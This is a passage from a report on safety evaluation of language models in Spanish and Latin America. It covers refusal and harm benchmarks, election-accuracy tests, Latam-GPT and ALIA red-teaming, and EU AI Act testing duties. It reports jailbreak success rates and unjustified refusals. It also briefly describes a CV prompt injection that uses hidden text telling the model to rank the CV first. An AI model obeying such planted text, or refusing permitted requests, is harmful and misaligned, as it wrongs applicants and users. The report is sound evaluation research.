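The annotators also separated helpful answers from refusals, and justified refusals from unjustified ones. Of the safe answers from Fanar, a model from Qatar, 6% were refusals without a good safety reason. If the evaluation had measured only the rate of harmful responses, these refusals would have counted in the model's favour.

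When Abed and colleagues tried GPT-4o as an automated judge, it flagged only about 22% of the answers that people had marked unsafe. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do much better.

The researchers ran the prompts only in Arabic. Without English results to compare, they can't establish their conclusion that safety in one language doesn't readily transfer to another.

A Spanish benchmark of this size seems feasible for a small team, but some categories would have few prompts. Only about 34 of the 801 Arabic prompts concern suicide and self-harm, so if a model answered half of them badly, the 95% margin of error would be about ±17 percentage points. The culture category would also need changes. In ASAS, it covers respect for local customs and religious values as well as accuracy, so a model could lose points for an answer that is true and harmless but unwelcome. People within the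 same Latin American country disagree deeply about abortion and same-sex marriage, so it would be safer to score answers about what the law permits and leave values out.

### False claims

Most political rumours are about particular people and events, so a benchmark of false claims quickly goes out of date and works poorly in other places. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems by building tests from fact-checks. They collected 9,815 articles in English, Spanish and Hindi on claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading, and grouped similar claims into broader stories. For each story, a language model mapped the people, places and events involved, then used the map to write a request for a social media post spreading the story. An automated judge decided whether the model under test had complied.

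The Spanish part used 646 claims, which formed 78 stories. All the claims came from Factchequeado and El Detector, which fact-check for Spanish speakers in the United States. The only other country in the experiment was India, so the results do not cover Latin America or Spain.

| Model | Complied in English (US) | Complied in Spanish (US) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 97% |
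| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 18% |

The four models tested, two from OpenAI and two Llama models, are now old. The OpenAI models complied with almost every request in both languages, so any difference between the languages could only be small. Both Llama models complied less often in Spanish. GPT-4o wrote the requests, so its own compliance rate may be too high, although the results were similar when Llama wrote them.

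The lists of people who came up most often in the Indian and American stories had no names in common. American rumours would probably be almost as foreign in Bogotá as in India, even in a Spanish test. A better test could draw on Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation that is already in the database Cuevas and colleagues used. They left it out because the database does not record which country each claim concerns, so someone would have to add that information by hand.

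Fact-checkers can also test chatbots. Chequeado's *¿Qué tan confiables son los chatbots para verificar afirmaciones políticas?* (2026) examined 106 answers from Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and the AI in Google's search engine about 14 statements by President Javier Milei. Such a test measures the danger to a user who wants to know whether something is true, rather than the danger from a user who is trying to spread a falsehood.

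The Social Science Research Council cites an audit of this second danger by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Leading chatbots failed 48% of the time in Spanish and 43% in English. The failure rate was lowest in French, at 34%, and highest in Russian, at 55%. NewsGuard attributes the poor results in Russian and Chinese to unreliable and state-controlled sources. If that is right, the quality of the news available in a language may matter more than how well a model understands the language.

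### Questions about elections

The most detailed tests of factual answers in Spanish are about elections, mostly in the United States. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in June 2026. The researchers asked the same seven questions about each of ten US states, plus eight about that state's own rules. Before scoring, they compiled a full answer to every question from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then checked 900 answers in each language.

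An answer counted as accurate and complete only if a voter could safely follow it, so an otherwise correct answer that left out a deadline did not count.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
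| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

The overall gap of 16 percentage points between English and Spanish is too large to be due to chance, though GPT-5.5's gap of 7 points could be. Outdated or wrong answers were more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). The rest of the gap came from omissions, even though the Spanish answers were no shorter. When asked whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

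Part of the problem may be that models looked things up less often in Spanish. About 3% of the English answers about disputed claims had no source, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers. Of the Spanish answers to the practical questions that had no source, fewer than one in ten were complete.

The models were much better at rejecting false claims about elections, with success rates of 91% in English and 89% in Spanish. However, most of those claims were famous, and journalists had already debunked them many times. Five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the models may not do as well on new or very local rumours.

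They chose states whose rules had recently changed, asked each question once, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. It is also unclear whether the Spanish gap would appear in Mexico or Colombia, where the electoral authorities publish rules in Spanish, so a model would not have to translate them.

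A smaller test before the 2024 US election found another kind of error, in which a model answered about the wrong country. For Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, fact-checkers asked five models 25 questions about voting in Arizona, in Spanish and in English. They found errors in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, a difference that could be chance with 125 answers in each language. When asked about a type of voter that exists only in Arizona, Llama 3 described how voting works in Mexico, apparently because the question was in Spanish.

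Published error rates for elections in Spanish-speaking Latin America are harder to find. On the day of Ecuador's presidential runoff in April 2025, Curvale asked five models who would win and whom they recommended voting for (*Inteligencia artificial y elecciones*). These two questions suit any election, so researchers in other countries could easily reuse them.

Brazil's rules for the 2026 election bar chatbots from recommending, ranking or giving opinions on candidates, even if the user asks. Weeks after the rules appeared, the news agency AFP asked chatbots for the best candidates, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all offered rankings. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) records a similar finding by the campaign group Ekō, which also tested Meta AI and reported false or misleading information. An American benchmark would probably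 treat a balanced ranking as harmless, because nothing in it is dangerous or false. Evaluators running a Brazilian test need only check whether the model named a favourite, which is much easier to score than bias.

### Advice that depends on the country

Similar tests of Spanish-language advice on self-harm, medicine, abortion, migration or violence against women are very hard to find. Brazilian researchers have turned medical and bar exams into Portuguese benchmarks, but these measure knowledge rather than the safety of advice. BabelSafe's legal rules are about AI regulation, so they do not cover these subjects.

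The US election test is the closest published example, because its questions are about what the law allows a person to do. It also shows that models can give outdated advice after a law changes. In Arizona, voters in 2026 have five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that officials cannot verify. Every model except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days, which would cause some voters to miss the real one. In 2024, Minnesota relaxed its rules on who may witness an absentee ballot, but models were still describing the old rules two years later.

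The answer can differ more sharply for Latin America. For example, a woman in Bogotá and a woman in Madrid could send the same message: *Estoy de 18 semanas y no quiero seguir con el embarazo. ¿Qué puedo hacer?* ("I'm 18 weeks pregnant and don't want to continue. What can I do?").

| | Colombia | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion on request | Until week 24 | Until week 14 |
| Her position at 18 weeks | She can have an abortion without giving a reason | She needs medical grounds, such as a serious risk to her health or a serious fetal anomaly |
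| A good first step | Contact her health insurer or a clinic that provides abortions, and say how far along she is | See a doctor quickly, because the limit on those grounds is week 22 |
| Emergency number | 123 | 112 |

If the model gives the answer for Spain to a woman in Colombia, it tells her she is too late when she still has six weeks. If it gives the answer for Colombia to a woman in Spain, she may lose days looking for a service she isn't legally entitled to. Either reply would look calm, accurate and helpful to a reviewer from the other country, so the scoring guide has to name the country for each item.

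When a user asks a legal question without naming a country, the best reply is to ask which one or to give the rules for several countries, clearly labeled. A test could present each question twice, once with the country and once without. In the version without it, scorers would separate models that ask from those that silently assume a country. A regional clue such as *no querés* in place of *no quieres* would make Spain unlikely but still leave several countries possible.

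Good advice depends on local services as much as on local laws. A woman whose partner hits her can call 016 in Spain or 155 in Colombia. A call to 016 does not appear on the phone bill but can stay in the phone's call log, so a careful answer tells her to delete it. Someone thinking about suicide can call 024 in Spain or the Línea de la Vida in Mexico, on 800 911 2000. A checker who looked only for a sympathetic tone and a helpline would pass an answer with the wrong number. Evaluators can start with these numbers because they are easy to check automatically.

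The answers to migration questions depend on the person's status as well as the country. For example, a Venezuelan without papers has broad access to public health care in Spain. In Colombia, she can generally count on emergency care but needs a permit to join the insurance system. Medical advice depends less on local law, but it still varies with local diseases, the names of medicines and what a pharmacy may sell without a prescription.

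A full test would be expensive to maintain. Fifty questions for 20 Spanish-speaking countries would need 1,000 separate answers, and a lawyer or health worker in each country would have to review them whenever the rules changed. De la Fuente and colleagues' mixture of standard and local questions would suit a smaller test that starts with a few countries whose laws differ most. Each answer should show when it was last checked, because a model that correctly applies a newer law could otherwise be marked wrong.

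A refusal can also harm the user, as in the clinic example, so annotators would have to decide whether each refusal was justified, as they did for ASAS.

### Sexual deepfakes

All these tests score written answers. Ford and colleagues included images in their prompts but did not ask models to make any. Yet some of the region's best-documented harm involves generated images. International IDEA's *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (2025) documents deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico. Women and LGBTQIA+ candidates suffered a disproportionate share of the attacks, including degrading content made without their consent. Private people are targets too. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than twenty local girls.

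No one could have foreseen either case from a chatbot's low harmful-response rate. To test for this harm, evaluators would have to give image models photographs of consenting adults, ask for sexual versions, and record whether the model or a filter stops the request. They cannot lawfully do the same with pictures of children, so they would have to check instead that the product rejects the request before it produces anything. Such tests would also miss apps designed to undress people. Finding and removing those apps is a job for regulators, app stores and the police.

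## How models built in Spain and Latin America are tested

Most of the models in the tests described so far came from companies in the United States, China or France. Spain's main public model has had safety training and red-teaming in Spanish, but the best-known Latin American model was released with no published safety results. One might expect local developers to test for local harms routinely, since they employ native speakers and work under local law.

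### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, coordinates Latam-GPT, an open language model intended to represent Latin America better than foreign models do. President Gabriel Boric presented it on February 10, 2026. On June 1 the team released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

Published descriptions of LatamGPT conflict on its size and the number of institutions involved. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* gives about 50 billion parameters and more than 30 institutions. Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) gives 70 billion parameters and 33 institutional alliances. The most reliable source is the model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model. LatamGPT's card, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (LatamGPT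 Team, 2026), lists 70 billion parameters, more than 75 institutions and data from 20 countries, including Brazil.

The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and continued its training on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of regional text, on subjects from food and festivals to politics and medicine. It then used example conversations to teach the model to follow instructions. The continued training cost about $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training a model of that size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Latam GPT*, a talk by the head of the pre-training team (Florez, 2026).

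A model's safety depends partly on the model it was built from. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 70B as a base model, which only continues text, and as an Instruct model, which Meta also trained to converse and to refuse harmful requests. The Latam-GPT team started from the base model, so Latam-GPT did not inherit Meta's refusal training.

Florez lists a further stage for Latam-GPT, alignment by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The model card mentions only the two earlier stages, so the released version seems to have skipped DPO, the stage in which developers often teach refusals. Its example conversations may include some refusals, but the team says they are meant to improve conversation, instruction following and usefulness.

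### Published tests of Latam-GPT

The model card contains no evaluation results. The team promised a technical report "soon", covering its evaluation method and the model's main limitations. As of early December 2026, no systematic safety results appear to be public, whether from red-teaming, bias tests or measurements of harmful responses.

The existing tests measure knowledge and ability. CENIA released two benchmarks of regional knowledge: CHOCLO, with questions built from Wikidata, and Trueque, drawn from six months of conversations with Latin American users. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher, ran both on the released LatamGPT model, along with Spanish versions of general tests. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) compares the model with Meta's Instruct model and two newer, smaller ones.

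| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Trueque (500 questions) | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |

Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is small, but too large to be due to chance given how many questions the test has. Its 2.6-point lead on Trueque could be due to chance. Its losses in general ability are much larger. Florez also reports that scores on MMLU, a related test of general knowledge, fell from 73% to 63% during continued training.

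Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Confirming this would require the version of the model from before it was trained on the example conversations, and the team has not released that version.

None of these tests measures refusals. A simple first safety test would be to give Latam-GPT and Meta's Instruct model the same harmful prompts in Spanish.

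For now, the LatamGPT Team leaves safety testing to the organisations that deploy the model. It advises them to evaluate the model in their own field, add filters, monitor errors and bias, and keep people in charge of critical decisions. It also tells them not to use the model in health, education, finance, justice or public safety without additional controls.

Some of those fields are among the first planned uses. In October 2026 CENIA and Microsoft signed a two-year agreement that includes case studies in education, public services and health, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). If the Colombian clinics in the earlier example switched to Latam-GPT, they could inspect the model, but they would have even less evidence of safety than their foreign supplier's English results provided.

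### Salamandra's red-teaming and bias tests

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, trained the Salamandra models from scratch on text in 35 European languages. The largest has 40 billion parameters. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies and colleagues, 2025) describes safety tests of the 7-billion-parameter conversational version in English, Spanish and Catalan. The tested model had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet gone through alignment.

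The researchers sampled 500 hostile prompts from each of three existing sets. They ran each prompt through the model three times and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge each exchange.

Two of the three Spanish sets were machine translations from English. People wrote the third in Spanish, but the researchers, many of them native speakers, found its quality poor.

In some categories the attacks succeeded up to 86% of the time. The model was most vulnerable to requests involving child sexual exploitation and defamation. Success rates were between 40% and 60% for violent crime, non-violent crime, self-harm and sexual content, and below 40% for hate and for weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones. Attacks generally worked about as often in Spanish as in English, or less often. Aya 23, a multilingual model of similar size, resisted attacks better in English.

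The comparison between languages is uncertain because the judge, Llama Guard 3, made obvious mistakes. It classed 40 to 60% of the prompts in two of the sets as safe, including some that were plainly harmful. It was not trained to moderate Catalan, and the researchers found errors in Spanish too. They did not have the time or money for human scoring, and they tested only single questions.

The same team checked for bias. On a preliminary version of EsBBQ, the 7-billion-parameter conversational model correctly answered "unknown" to only 7% of ambiguous questions. In a separate test, the team had the two smaller base models write about different social groups and classified the text as positive, negative or neutral. The results differed significantly between minority and majority groups only when the smallest model wrote in English. This is weak evidence that the models are fair in Spanish,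 because the team had translated the test from English and it covered only gender, sexual orientation and race.

### ALIA's safety training

ALIA, the centre's newer model family, has had much more safety training. BSC-LT's *ALIA 40b instruct 2606* describes how, for the June 2026 release, annotators wrote harmful requests and language models generated variations on them. The result was 18,033 prompts in five languages, covering 12 kinds of harm.

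Several models then answered each prompt, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 rated how harmful the answers were. The developers used these ratings to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained ALIA on the pairs with DPO.

Spanish had the most safety prompts, 5,875 against 1,867 in English, which reverses the usual imbalance. The subjects were less even:

| Kind of harm | Safety prompts in Spanish |
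|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 982 |
| Violent crimes | 943 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 722 |
| Hate | 346 |
| Specialised advice | 82 |
| All 12 kinds | 5,875 |

Specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law accounts for only 1.4% of the Spanish prompts. The developers have published the dataset, so others could easily improve it by adding Latin American questions about abortion, medicines or migration.

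The developers also red-teamed the finished model in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English, with prompts from their own annotators. Attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time on average. This figure cannot be compared with Salamandra's 86%, because the 86% was the worst result for any category and came from different prompts and a different judge.

BSC-LT does not give the number of prompts or break the result down by type of harm or language. The 4.5% success rate could, for example, come from rates of 2% in four languages and 14.5% in the fifth.

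DeepSeek-V3 judged both the answers used in training and those from red-teaming. If it misses a Colombian insult or an unsafe dose, ALIA may learn to produce that answer, and the test will count it as safe. The annotators validated the judge's instructions, which reduces this risk, but a second judge or a sample of human verdicts would be stronger evidence.

BSC-LT calls the alignment "preliminary" and warns that the model may still comply with malicious prompts. A broader evaluation of safety and bias was still under way in June, and a full report was due to follow. The developers recommend extra filters and human oversight, and advise against using the model in critical applications without extensive testing.

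The red-teaming results also give no separate figure for any regional variety. Four of the five languages are official somewhere in Spain, and the other is English, so the 4.5% is a poor guide to how ALIA would respond to a teenager writing in Chilean slang. Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card* describes a version without the conversational and safety training, which anyone can also download, so an organisation that builds on ALIA has to check which version it is using.

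### La Leaderboard and Brazil's exam benchmarks

Locally made tests can be useful even for foreign models. La Leaderboard publicly ranks language models by their performance in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. SomosNLP, an international community of Spanish-speaking language-technology researchers, leads the project, and research groups contribute datasets. The leaderboard's first version combined 66 datasets and ranked 50 models.

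The tasks mostly measure how well a model can answer questions, summarise a text, judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and so on. Two of the datasets made for the ranking, AQuAS and RagQuAS, test question answering. A high score on such tasks does not show whether a model would refuse a harmful request, such as one for help poisoning someone.

SomosNLP recognised the gap early. *The #Somos600M Project* (2024) announced plans to add evaluations of bias and hate speech. Testing only whether models can label abusive comments would not fill the gap.

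Coverage of Latin America is also limited. *La Leaderboard* (2025) describes datasets in the Spanish of Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but estimates that less than 25% of the Spanish datasets come from Latin America. The organisers planned a hackathon with Latin American research groups to increase that share. The ranking included no Indigenous languages of the region. It also left out proprietary models, so buyers could not use it to choose between products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

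The organisers advised contributors of new datasets to make users request access, so that developers would not train on the answers. AQuAS and RagQuAS both do this. A safety benchmark would need similar protection, but too much secrecy would keep out the small research groups that might use it.

Brazil has a comparable set of ability tests in Portuguese, many based on national exams. BLUEX uses university entrance exams, OAB-Bench uses the bar exam, and HealthQA-BR uses exams for health professionals. Building local tests this way is efficient because Brazilian experts have already written the questions and official answers. Researchers in Mexico or Colombia could do the same with their own countries' exams.

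### Whether local models make evaluation easier

Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, argues that Latin American academics have had few chances to work deeply with large language models. Rivero quotes Soto comparing this to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Researchers can experiment on a model if its weights are available.

A safety tester who runs the model on their own machine does not risk having their account suspended, and the developer cannot replace the model halfway through the test. The tester can also examine the model's internals or retrain it to see whether a fault disappears. With access to the training data, they can check whether it contains a benchmark's answers or look for the source of a stereotype.

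Araujo's comparison is good evidence for this argument, because one outside researcher could test Latam-GPT without waiting for CENIA's report. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues could also calculate the probability Salamandra assigned to each possible answer in EsBBQ, which many commercial interfaces do not allow.

However, foreign models can offer these advantages too. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also have downloadable weights, and researchers used them in many of the experiments described earlier. Local developers can go further by being open about their data, and ALIA has done more of this than Latam-GPT. The centre has published ALIA's conversational and safety training data, whereas Latam-GPT's main training dataset was due to be released later, according to its model card.

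Running a large model is also expensive. Latam-GPT's weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hosting companies offer cheaper access, but the version in Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) stores the weights at lower precision, which can change a model's answers slightly, so testers would need to record which version they used.

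A more serious objection is that most users rely on foreign models, so testing local ones does little for them. In July 2026, LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, showed 891 downloads of the main model. ALIA's June release had 1,059 in a month. Microsoft estimates that 24.0% of working-age people in Chile, or roughly three million, and 25.9% in Colombia used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TeleSemana.

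Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a ministry could download a model once and serve a million people with it. Microsoft's estimates also do not separate local models from foreign ones. Even so, the difference is so large that foreign models almost certainly account for most use. Rivero expects their advantage to last, because large companies can cheaply adapt their products to the region. Gemma's 13-point lead over Latam-GPT on Trueque suggests that a foreign model can already do better on some questions about Latin America.

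The objection is weaker against the tests and data that a local project produces. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that newer models will soon overtake Latam-GPT, but that its regional data and benchmarks will remain useful for any model. CENIA could build a safety benchmark with the same network of institutions and run it on ChatGPT and Gemini as well as on its own model. The regional AI index that CENIA produces with CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, already calls for rigorous evaluation of safety and alignment.

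## Spain: who must test what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires companies to test some AI systems before selling them. It applies directly in Spain, including to companies from outside the EU that sell there. Its strictest testing duties cover high-risk systems, which are used for purposes the Act lists as serious for safety or rights, such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them to December 2027. The amended wording is easiest to follow in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks each change.

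The Act leaves each country to name its own supervisors and write its own rules on fines. Spain's government has proposed both in a bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), which parliament has not yet passed.

### A hiring tool from design to market

Suppose a company in Dublin sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and some of its customers are employers in Spain. Under the Act, the Dublin company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Article 6 exempts some tools in the listed fields from the high-risk category, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But a tool in those fields that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess them, is always high-risk, so this one doesn't qualify for the exemption.

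Under Article 9, the provider must first identify how the tool could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and through reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might give lower scores to women who took time off to look after children, or to applicants with Moroccan names. The provider must then reduce these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 9 also contains the main duty to test. The provider must test the tool before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set beforehand, so that it cannot run a test first and then decide that the score was good enough. However, the provider chooses the thresholds, and the Act requires only that they suit the tool's purpose.

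For example, the provider might require the tool to shortlist at least 85% of qualified applicants. The provider tests it on 800 CVs in Spanish and 200 in Catalan, all from qualified people, and the tool shortlists 90% of the Spanish CVs and 78% of the Catalan ones. The overall rate is 87.6%, so the tool passes. If the 85% threshold applied to each language separately, the tool would fail on the Catalan CVs.

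Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess. The provider must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act comes closest to requiring locally grounded evaluation in Article 10(4), under which the data must reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the tool will be used, as far as the tool's purpose requires.

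Suitable test CVs for this tool would list *Formación Profesional*, Spain's vocational qualifications, and degrees from Latin American universities, and would be written in different varieties of Spanish. A Colombian lorry driver may write *manejar* for "drive" where a Spaniard writes *conducir*, and in Spain *manejar* usually means "handle". Providers have a reason to collect such data because, under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the place of use.

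Many providers build on another company's language model and can't see or change its training data. Under Article 10(6), when developers build a system without training a model, the main data rules apply only to the test data. It is debatable whether a provider that only writes instructions for a foreign model can rely on this. Even if it can, its test data must suit Spain.

Testing for ethnic bias raises a privacy problem, because EU law strictly limits the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and invented or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards. Paired tests that change a single detail in each application, as in the Bogotá hiring example, can often avoid the problem because the applicants can be invented.

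Article 15 requires the tool to be appropriately accurate and to resist both errors and attempts to manipulate it. For instance, an applicant might hide white text in a CV, perhaps in Galician, instructing the model to rank that CV first. The Act sets no minimum accuracy or standard test, although the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks. The provider must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups.

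### Who checks the tests

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets all these requirements. Article 43 lets providers of hiring tools do this themselves, so no independent tester has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. Outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

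The provider compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years. Small companies can fill in a simplified form, but they must still test their tools.

An unplanned change that affects compliance requires a new assessment. This could apply when a supplier replaces the model inside the tool. A provider that reserved the right to change models without retesting would be taking a legal risk. Like the Colombian clinics, the provider therefore needs its supplier to notify it of model changes.

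Once the tool is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against applicants could count. Employers must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. A Spanish law of 2021 entitles workers' representatives to know the rules and parameters behind algorithms that affect hiring.

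### What requires testing in Spanish

Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not name any language, so any duty to test in Spanish or a co-official language such as Catalan, Basque or Galician has to follow from the tool's purpose and the people it assesses.

| Step | What the Act requires | Tests in Spanish | Tests in a co-official language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Tests before sale, against preset thresholds | Implied if the tool is for CVs in Spanish | Implied if such CVs are part of its purpose |
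| Data (Article 10) | Representative data that suits the place of use | Strongly implied | Implied if such CVs are part of its purpose |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Accuracy figures and clear information for employers | Not required, though employers must understand the text | Not required |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | An appropriate, consistent level | Implied | Implied if such CVs are part of its purpose |
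| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The provider's own check of the steps above | Nothing further | Nothing further |

A provider that sells a tool for reading CVs in Spanish but has tested it only on English ones has no evidence to show an inspector that the tool works consistently for its purpose.

The case for requiring tests in Catalan, Basque and Galician is much weaker, because the provider defines the tool's intended purpose in its instructions and sales material and could limit it to CVs in Spanish. An employer in Bilbao that used the tool on Basque CVs would then be departing from the instructions and would take on much of the responsibility. A provider that advertises the tool for all of Spain without that limit could hardly claim that Basque CVs were unforeseeable.

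If the provider tests only 20 Basque CVs from qualified people and the tool shortlists 16, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the tool could work as well in Basque as in Spanish or far worse. The Act sets no minimum number of test items for a language.

The AI Act's explicit language rules cover documents, not tests. For example, authorities can ask for documentation in a language they easily understand. The Spanish bill would also let a supervisor require warnings to users inside an AI system, in languages the supervisor specifies. Both rules help people read about a system's faults only after someone has found them.

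### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The hiring tool is a system, but the language model inside it is probably a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office in Brussels. According to its preamble, the Spanish bill follows this division, so Spain's rules on fines do not cover breaches that fall to the Commission.

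Since August 2025, every provider of such a model has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Only providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them for that risk, including through red-teaming. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, a model with 40 billion parameters would pass this threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. The leading American models exceed the threshold, but Spain's ALIA almost certainly does not.

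The AI Office can demand information and test a model itself or through outside experts, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers. But the duty to evaluate models, like Article 9, does not mention languages. It also concerns very large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a wrong abortion deadline in Spanish would not normally count as one.

As a result, the law does not clearly require anyone to test for many of the harms described in earlier sections. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system merely because it gives health information, such as when a woman in Madrid asks it about abortion at 18 weeks. A clinic's chatbot would generally be high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device that needs outside approval or sorted emergency patients by urgency. Otherwise, the Act mainly requires the chatbot to tell users that they are talking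 to a machine. Consumer, health and privacy laws still apply to it.

The split also affects investigations. If AESIA suspected that the hiring tool's bias came from the underlying model but couldn't get the necessary information from the model's developer, it could ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office also has powers over systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the most widely used chatbots are supervised largely from Brussels.

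### The Spanish supervisors

Under the bill, AESIA would share the supervision of AI systems with several existing bodies. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of government slides, describes AESIA as the "referee" among them.

| Authority | Main systems it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Hiring, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services, and duties to disclose AI use |
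| AEPD, the data protection agency, and its regional counterparts | Most biometric identification and categorisation, migration and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Courts and policing |
| Bank of Spain and CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance |
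| Existing product regulators | AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The case for sharing the work is that a banking supervisor already understands credit and an insurance supervisor risk pricing. But testing a language model for bias requires other skills, and seven or eight bodies may each struggle to recruit people with those skills. The bill partly addresses this by letting AESIA give the others technical support. If a product regulator reports that it lacks the means to supervise AI, AESIA does so in its place until the regulator has the means.

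AESIA is responsible for the hiring tool, but the data protection agency would be involved too. It already enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which an employer generally has to assess the privacy risks before using software to rank people, and applicants have rights against fully automated decisions. The agency could therefore investigate the tool well before December 2027. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but the agency can't use it to punish a company merely for failing to run the tests in Article 9 of the AI Act.

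The bill would also make the agency responsible for the Act's bans on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. According to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026), the bill worries the country's highest data protection authority, which warned that "society must be vigilant".

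### AESIA's origins and resources

Spain decided to create a dedicated AI supervisor before the EU had finished writing the AI Act. The 2022 state budget set aside €5 million for the agency, the government approved its statute in August 2023, and it began work in A Coruña in 2024.

AESIA currently has limited independence because it belongs to the same ministry that promotes the use of AI. The bill would require the government to begin turning AESIA into a more autonomous public body within six months. The new rules would have to protect it from outside instructions, limit the grounds for dismissing its directors, and guarantee it enough money, staff and technical resources. Until these rules take effect, AESIA could not supervise systems intended to influence elections, presumably because a government should not control the body that supervises such systems.

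Those guarantees matter because the workload could be large. Besides supervising the fields in the table, AESIA would receive all complaints about AI systems and pass them to the right authority within ten working days. It would also chair a committee of the supervisors, represent them in dealings with the EU, and be responsible for anything the bill does not assign to another authority. Every two years, the supervisors would have to tell the European Commission whether their staff and budgets were adequate, which would help outsiders judge their capacity better than a list of powers does.

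### Whether AESIA tests models itself

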